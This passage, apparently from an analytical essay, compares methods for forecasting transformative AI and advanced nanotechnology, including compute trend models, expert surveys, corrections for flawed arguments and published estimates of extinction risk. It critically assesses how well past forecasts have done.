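1. Guess how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, and gave each a weight.
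2. Forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year, from trends in spending and in the price of chips.
3. Adjust for algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more out of the same chips. The result is called effective compute.
4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the amount needed.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten, attributes the forecast's error to the third step, although critics mostly attacked the comparisons with biology in the first. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

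Because growth compounds, a mistake like this about its rate has a large effect. Suppose AI in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute than it had. If effective compute multiplies by 3.6 each year, reaching that amount takes about 22 years. If it multiplies by 10.7, it takes less than 12. At the faster rate, a thousandfold mistake about the amount needed would move the date by only about three years.

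Cotra based the 30% mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a harder and less well-defined task. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy improvements remain. Cotra had said she spent less time on the rate of progress than on any other input. The model also used a single value for this rate instead of a range, so the final forecast looked more certain than it was.

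The *AI Futures Model* uses a trend in what AI can do instead of a comparison with brains. It starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AI Futures Project extended this trend to the point where a company could replace all its programmers with AI. The model then simulates how automated coding speeds up research, how AI gets better at choosing experiments, and whether the resulting improvements are self-reinforcing. Running it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs produces a spread of dates.

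Some of those inputs come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Switching to this model moved the group's median date for full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because of better modelling of automated research and less because of new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that judgement brings the date forward by about six months.

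By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time-horizon method, which had "huge weaknesses" according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for AI to replace a programming staff, or whether any finite one would be. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. The group would prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend that trend, although this requires knowing the speed-up accurately.

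Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates, and the result depended on which estimates they used. Matching the November figure alone gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a match with a lower figure for May made the forecast slower. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

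Discarding the futures that didn't happen is reasonable if the model is basically right. But a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model and thought a better one would have given this result a 40% chance. If they trust METR's estimate, they should now think the model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

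Despite these problems, trend models are the best of the four methods for AI in 2026, because they use the most relevant evidence and show which assumptions matter. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group defended an earlier model by saying that the alternative to modelling was intuition alone, and that using both was better. Advanced nanotechnology doesn't yet have a comparable trend. A plot of the number of atoms in CBN's carbon structures would have only a few points from one company, and would not show how many atoms a useful machine needs or when machines might begin to build other machines.

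### Asking experts

Since trend models contain so much judgement, another approach is to ask experts for theirs directly. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival. Answers to the second question varied a lot between the groups.

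| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 50% |

The overall median was 75%, higher than in three of the four groups, because the most confident group supplied 42% of the replies. The two groups with the highest response rates had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, so they knew who was asking. Seventy-one of the most-cited authors didn't reply, and nobody knows what they would have said. People who find a question silly are probably less likely to answer it.

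Survey results also depend on how the answers are averaged. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the 90% date they reported is too early.

Wording can make as much difference as the choice of experts. In an extreme case, the 2023 survey's answers for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the chance of success by a given year, or for the year in which the chance reaches a given level. People with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both,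 so the difference suggests that many respondents form their opinion while filling in the survey.

Averages of opinions can also be inconsistent with one another, as Beard and colleagues point out. Suppose one expert gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it does, another says 50% for both, and a third says 2% and 90%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction from superintelligence. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 1.8%, 25% and 1.8%, and the median of those is 1.8%.

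In many fields, forecasters can improve an average of predictions by giving more weight to people with good track records. This is hard to do here because, as Sarma and colleagues note, there are no resolved AGI forecasts to test anyone against, and success with short-range questions may not carry over. "Superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on questions about world events, did noticeably worse when predicting more than 12 months ahead.

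Snodin's impression is that most researchers in the relevant fields have never heard of APM, so a survey about advanced nanotechnology would mainly record their first reactions.

Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work in which David Manheim faced a similar difficulty when he asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They first disputed that this could happen, so he asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and got them to imagine what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. Only one still called it impossible, now giving the reason that public health services would always respond well enough. Asking a chemist what would have to be true for a nanofactory to work would probably be more informative than asking for a percentage straight away, but pressing people to imagine something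 can also make it seem more likely than it is.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Each of these methods gives a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the event, then

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound),

where "sound" means that the argument contains no serious mistake.

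Suppose a physicist calculates a one in a million chance that advanced nanotechnology can be built. Suppose we think the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and would give the technology a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance that the argument is sound and the technology can be built is 0.9 × 0.000001, or less than one in a million. The chance that the argument is unsound and the technology can be built is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The overall chance is therefore about 0.5%, five thousand times the physicist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the physicist made a mistake.

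The same applies to a claim that something is impossible. Someone in 2001 who was 90% sure that Smalley's "fingers" argument ruled out nanofactories, and would otherwise have given them a 20% chance, should still have given them a 2% chance.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating how likely an argument is to be sound by looking separately at its theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. If we are 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 96% sure of the calculations, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. This division fits the dispute over *Nanosystems* well. Jones accepted Drexler's theory and calculations on thermal motion but objected that the model covered only the tip of an arm.

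Mistakes in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors that need not change a conclusion.

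An extremely small probability is therefore hard to take literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the argument behind that figure had only a one in a million chance of being wrong, and a disaster would then have a one in a million chance of happening, the overall probability would be 10⁻¹², which is still reassuring but 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

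When an argument gives a chance close to zero, allowing for a mistake in the argument raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. For estimates in the middle of the range, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that admitting a possible mistake makes us less certain without telling us whether the probability should go up or down. Suppose a model gives superintelligence a 99% chance by some date. If we think the model is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise say 40%, we should say 87%. If the model had given 50%, we should say 48%.

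No argument is ever certain, so the problem never goes away, but a second argument that independently reaches the same conclusion can make it much smaller. With two such arguments against nanotechnology, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%, and the 0.5% in the example falls to about 0.05%. This calculation assumes that the two don't share a weakness. Two simulations that use the same faulty estimate of friction, for example, are not much better than one.

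To apply the correction, we still need a probability for the case in which the argument fails, and base rates are a good way to estimate it. Once we set the detailed argument aside, we are left with roughly the evidence Davidson's method uses, namely how long people have tried and how often similar projects succeed.

A published margin of error usually doesn't cover this kind of mistake. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR got 1.1, which is outside that interval and would mean hardly any acceleration.

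### Which method to use

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods for estimating the probability of existential hazards. They judged how rigorous each method is, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are for policy. Six of the ten are most relevant here.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
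| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting existing large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These informal ratings concern the chance of a disaster, whereas forecasters of AI and nanotechnology often ask only when something will arrive, but the pattern is still informative. Snodin's chain is a simple model filled in with one person's opinions, so it combines two of the easiest methods and their weaknesses. The *AI Futures Model* doesn't fit neatly into any row. It is far more detailed than the simple models in the review, but there have been no intelligence explosions to test it on, whereas meteorologists can test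 a climate model on past weather.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum stresses that nobody can work out the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe from past events alone. He also argues that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but think researchers could easily improve both rigor and ease of use.

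Their main recommendation for AI is structured questioning of experts. Every AI source in their original review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, usually by averaging survey answers. In the Delphi technique, experts instead give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone else's, and then revise their estimates. This would show whether experts disagree about the evidence or understood the question differently, although it would not remove the uncertainty.

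Others have proposed giving a panel the results of every method and asking for one overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that this would hide the differences between the methods, which are often informative. For AI, as of 2026, base rates give a probability of a few per cent by 2040, while trend models point to the next few years. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because the gap exists mainly because base rates leave out all the progress in AI since 1956. For nanotechnology, leaving out partial progress matters much less, so a base rate adjusted for doubts about feasibility is a reasonable starting point.

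## What probabilities have been given, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The median estimate was 5% for human extinction caused by molecular nanotechnology weapons and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. No other risk on the list got a higher estimate, and all wars combined got 4%. Published estimates for the two technologies have since diverged widely.

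The 2008 figures are chances of catastrophe. A chance of arrival is a different thing, because a technology can arrive without causing a disaster.

### Chances of catastrophe

The 2008 respondents gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that nanotechnology weapons would kill at least a million people, and 10% for AI. Their median estimate for human extinction was 5% in both cases. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but it suggests they thought one in five such nanotechnology disasters would kill everyone, compared with one in two for AI.

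Their answers also imply that the median respondent saw at least a 25% chance of nanotechnology weapons existing before 2100, since the weapons would have to exist to kill a million people. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that this kind of nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away. Anyone who agreed with him would have put the chance of these weapons killing a million people before 2100 near zero, however dangerous they thought the weapons would be.

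Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant zero. They also mention two biases that could have inflated the estimates. People tend to give a higher total when a question splits a risk into named parts, and they overrate dangers that come easily to mind.

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, covered twelve dangers and estimated how likely most of them were to end human life or cause a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave unaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He discussed nanotechnology but gave it no separate estimate, including it instead among "other" human-made risks, which together got 1 in 50.

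The table also includes two surveys of AI experts and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to change each other's minds.

| Date | Source | Advanced nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom (medians) | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident, before 2100 | 5% before 2100 |
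| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom (mean) | – | 18%, if human-level AI arrives |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | 0.01% within 100 years | 0–10% within 100 years |
| 2020 | Ord | No separate figure | 10% within 100 years |
| 2022 | Persuasion Tournament (medians) | – | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38%, before 2100 |
| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | – | 38–51% of respondents gave at least 10% |

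The figure for nanotechnology fell from 5% to 0.01% in seven years, although no experiment in that time showed that Drexler's factory couldn't work. The two sources define the outcome slightly differently, but that can't explain a 500-fold drop. Most of the drop is probably due to different people making the estimates.

The AI figures also depend heavily on who was asked. The 18% average in Müller and Bostrom's survey combines 24% from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% from those at the philosophy conference, 8% from the most-cited AI authors and 6% from the Greek AI association. In larger surveys of AI researchers, the median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). It is a little suspicious that the median stayed the same while the technology changed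 so much.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist perspective. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, replied in a *FAQ* on its methods that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how robust the surveys are. People inside AI companies have also given high estimates. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

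### Chances of arrival

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive now range from next year to the second half of the century. Ege Erdil gave one of the later forecasts among AI researchers in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

| Date | Source | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom (medians) | Human-level AI, then superintelligence | 50% by 2040, then 75% within a further 30 years |
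| 2013 | Hanson | Advanced nanotechnology | 100–300 years away |
| 2015 | Drexler and Phoenix, in Open Philanthropy | APM that could change society | Perhaps within a decade, given heavy investment and an agreed route |
| 2022 | Snodin | Advanced nanotechnology | 20–70% possible at all; if so, median 2110 |
| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
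| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | Artificial general intelligence | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029; full automation, median 2040 |

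AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date barely changed in the first results from the 2022 survey, which put it at 2059, but moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047.

The expert panel of spring 2026 seems more cautious than the November forecasts. Its median expert gave about a 20% chance that most panel members would agree by 2039 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 60% by 2065. These figures include a 20% chance that this doesn't happen this century. But the panel answered months before METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, and respondents had to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel's early results, after an error over a question framed this way.

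People who accept METR's findings still disagree about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

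### How recent AI forecasts did

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but many forecasters also predicted benchmark scores and revenues for 2025 and 2026. Benjamin Todd, who argued in a March 2025 article that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of such predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred.

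| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
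| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two questions were well above average, so most other people missed by even more. On mathematics, the researchers expected to wait almost 30 years, but the wait was less than two. Their answer comes from the December 2024 survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it so soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

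Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months tended to take between six and 18. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought extreme, did well. Events moved at 70–90% of the pace it described, though its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

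Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

This record is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the misses were not independent. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so everyone who forecast this way underestimated progress on nearly every question. Todd also misread how scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

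Other forecasters did much better over part of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise describes the 2025 forecasts as about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

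The forecasters in AI Futures Project's account had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. People who expected 2030 were also right about benchmarks, which is weak evidence that 2030 is a better guess than the expert panel's 2050. The evidence is weak because someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much the tests leave out.

The groups that expected the slowest progress have also been raising their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour coding tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Even 2028 may be too late. On 8 May 2026, while the panel was still answering, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new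 model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the superforecasters' and experts' medians. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by December was on track.

### "Within a decade", if someone pays

In the best-known recent forecast for nanotechnology, Drexler and Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that dangerous or transformative APM might be possible within a decade if there were substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. The other three experts in that investigation, Moriarty, Jones and the neuroengineer Adam Marblestone, thought it was further off.

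A decade later there is no such technology, but this doesn't show that Drexler and Phoenix were wrong, because their condition was never fully met. There has been some serious funding, including a $220 million budget for CBN's five-year project, which is more than the roughly $150 million over ten years that Jones told Open Philanthropy would significantly grow the field. But there has been no agreement on a route, since CBN took the hard one and Drexler prefers the soft one.

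The wording makes the forecast even harder to score, because Drexler and Phoenix didn't say how much investment counts as substantial, and "might be possible" fits almost any outcome. It could have been useful if they had given a sum of money, a probability and some results to expect after three or five years. Without these, a supporter can always say that the money was too little or went to the wrong project.

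We can still test the two sides' explanations for slow progress. Drexler blamed a lack of consensus, which kept research unfocused, while Jones blamed the difficulty of the science. If Drexler was right, a focused and well-funded team should have moved quickly. CBN was such a team, and after about nine years it can control a few reactions well but has built nothing like a machine. That slightly favours Jones's explanation, although Drexler could fairly answer that he would have spent the money differently.

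It is too early to test the long-range forecasts, since Hanson's earliest date is 2113 and Snodin's median is 2110. Most nanotechnology forecasts therefore cannot be scored yet, which is a reason for less confidence in all of them, including the pessimistic ones.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They start from political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and a number carries no authority by itself. They think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here:

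- *Past cases.* Insurers can price car accidents because they have data on similar drivers, and a different choice of data might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no similar cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.
- *A reliable model.* Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.
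- *Judgement.* In the Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and money for persuading others. Their written reasons were mostly the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that for very rare events, a good track record can't make up for the lack of an explanation. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the two answer different questions, telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

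This overstates the problem. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects both scores in much the same way. Under the first rule, roughly a thousand questions with true probabilities spread evenly below 1% would then be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number from the higher end of their range.

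They accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their argument therefore weakens estimates of the chance of catastrophe much more than estimates of the chance that the technology arrives. It also applies more to when somebody will build a nanofactory than to whether one can work, because the latter is a question about physics that we could one day answer with a good enough model, as we do for asteroids.

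Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They object to these particular probabilities for lack of evidence. Some replies miss this argument. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), for example, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, gives better reasons for using numbers. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that everyone makes claims about the future and that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Numbers also show how much an opinion has changed. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Over the same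 weeks, *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera ran articles arguing that Russia would probably or certainly not invade, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility".

Hickman adds that people who disagree about extinction can still agree on what would make them more worried, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, how much each person should raise their estimate of extinction would depend on how surprised they were. Someone who had given the attack an 80% chance should raise theirs by a quarter at most, for example from 10% to 12.5%, while someone who had given it 1% might have to raise theirs a hundredfold. Hickman's example has a thousandfold rise, which is more than is mathematically possible. Writing such forecasts down in advance makes it harder to explain away a surprise.

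A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made perhaps the sharpest objection to it. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would be unnecessary or would make things worse, yet Narayanan and Kapoor claim both. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who should bear the consequences of ignorance, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

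Another commenter noted that the probability depends on what people do. Unlike an estimate of asteroid risk, an estimate of AI risk has to account for human action, because companies build the systems that pose the risk and also work to make them controllable. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about forecasts in general and recommend asking how the probability would change under different policies.

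Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if we trust any of these numbers, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', since training in forecasting usually beats knowledge of the subject. In Todd's results, however, the superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI's capabilities over the following two years. They could still be right about extinction, which depends on much more than capabilities, but the case for automatically preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3% is weaker than it was in 2024.

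Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify choosing a figure like 3% over 0.38%, but the numbers are still useful because they show that informed people put the risk anywhere from well under 1% to above 10%, which is already much higher than the risks most governments prepare for. More data won't soon help, as titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, not the ones people fear.

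### How wide an honest range should be

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those polled said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. They also note that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made.

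These errors can be compared as multiples of the waiting time. Simon's predicted wait of 20 years has grown to more than 60, and company leaders' predicted wait of six months grew to as many as 18, an error of up to threefold. AI researchers, by contrast, overestimated the wait for a major mathematical result by a factor of about 17. That was an extreme case, but if the expert panel's median of 2050 were wrong by the same factor, artificial general intelligence would arrive in late 2027. If a forecast of "in about a year" were too short by a factor of three, the date would move to around 2030. With margins of error that match forecasters' past accuracy, the November forecasts and the panel's therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

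Recent forecasts have often been too slow, but people who have already switched to the faster trend would count that evidence twice if they moved their dates earlier again. Todd, for example, had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November updates but worries that some people are now overreacting. The better response to a poor record is to widen the forecast range on both sides.

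A fair range for the chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2029 is about 10–70%. The upper end is slightly above the highest figure that Lifland and colleagues gave for a year earlier, and the lower end is half of Erdil's estimate because the expert panel's answers imply a lower chance. The range for advanced nanotechnology by 2040, not counting any help from AI, is about 0.1–5%. Hanson's guess implies almost zero, the base rate adjusted for doubts about feasibility gives 2%, and CBN's results might justify a somewhat higher figure. Both ranges are uncomfortably wide, but they don't overlap, even though the nanotechnology forecast covers eleven more years. In 2008, the conference participants thought the two technologies were about equally likely to end the human race.

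## How does the probability of one technology depend on the other?

The range of 0.1–5% for advanced nanotechnology by 2040 excludes help from AI, which is now the most likely reason nanotechnology would arrive that soon. AI systems that could do the work of millions of researchers might design and test nanoscale machines much faster than people have. Forecasting nanotechnology therefore requires forecasting AI, though AI forecasts depend much less on nanotechnology.

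### Snodin's estimate for 2040

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin split the chance according to which technology comes first. He gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI before it. For the opposite order he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040;
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible;
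- a 40% chance that, if both are true, it arrives in the time left between transformative AI and 2040.

The product is about 3%, which brings the total to 4–5%. Even in 2022, when Snodin thought transformative AI by 2040 was unlikely, most of his probability for nanotechnology came from futures in which AI arrived first.

Snodin's 1–2% estimate also relies on AI. A commenter on the post put the chance below 1 in 10,000, because no existing research programme would get there by 2040 and a small number of researchers would need several breakthroughs in a row. Snodin replied that he mainly had in mind a very powerful AI, just short of transformative, that speeds up the relevant science. He also thought 99.99% confidence was hard to justify, since in extreme cases some seemingly solid assumption usually turns out to be wrong. The commenter worried that this reasoning would give a series of increasingly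 specific scenarios roughly the same probability. That is a fair objection to using general caution as a reason for 1%, but it doesn't affect the part of the estimate that comes from AI.

The 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040 now looks low. Forecasters still disagree widely, and many of their forecasts are about AI's capabilities, not its effects on the world, but we can use 80% instead as an illustration. The AI-led chance then becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, five times as high as before. The 1–2% should shrink because there are fewer futures in which nanotechnology could come first. If it shrinks in proportion to the chance of reaching 2040 without transformative AI, which falls from 84% to 20%, it becomes 0.2–0.5%. The total is then about 16%, and nearly all of it depends on AI.

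The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at 80%, 50% and 40%. The low value for AI is roughly what the spring 2026 expert panel implied, and the range for feasibility is Snodin's. The range in the last row is an assumption about what informed people might defend.

| Input | Range | AI-led chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2040 | 20–100% | 4–20% |
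| Advanced nanotechnology is feasible | 20–70% | 6–22% |
| It arrives in the time left | 5–90% | 2–36% |

The last input matters most to someone who already expects transformative AI before 2040, and it depends on when the AI arrives. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 2022 and 2040, it would leave nine years before 2040 on average. If the chance of success is the same each year and comes to 40% over nine years, the chance of success within *t* years is 1 − 0.6^(*t*/9). AI that arrives at the start of 2028 leaves 12 years and gives a 49% chance, while arrival at the start of 2038 leaves two years and gives 11%.

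### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best general case for a high figure. They argue that once AI matches human researchers, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress within about ten years, unless people agree to slow down. They start with a standard model from economics:

growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ / *A*^β.

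Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is total research effort and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find.

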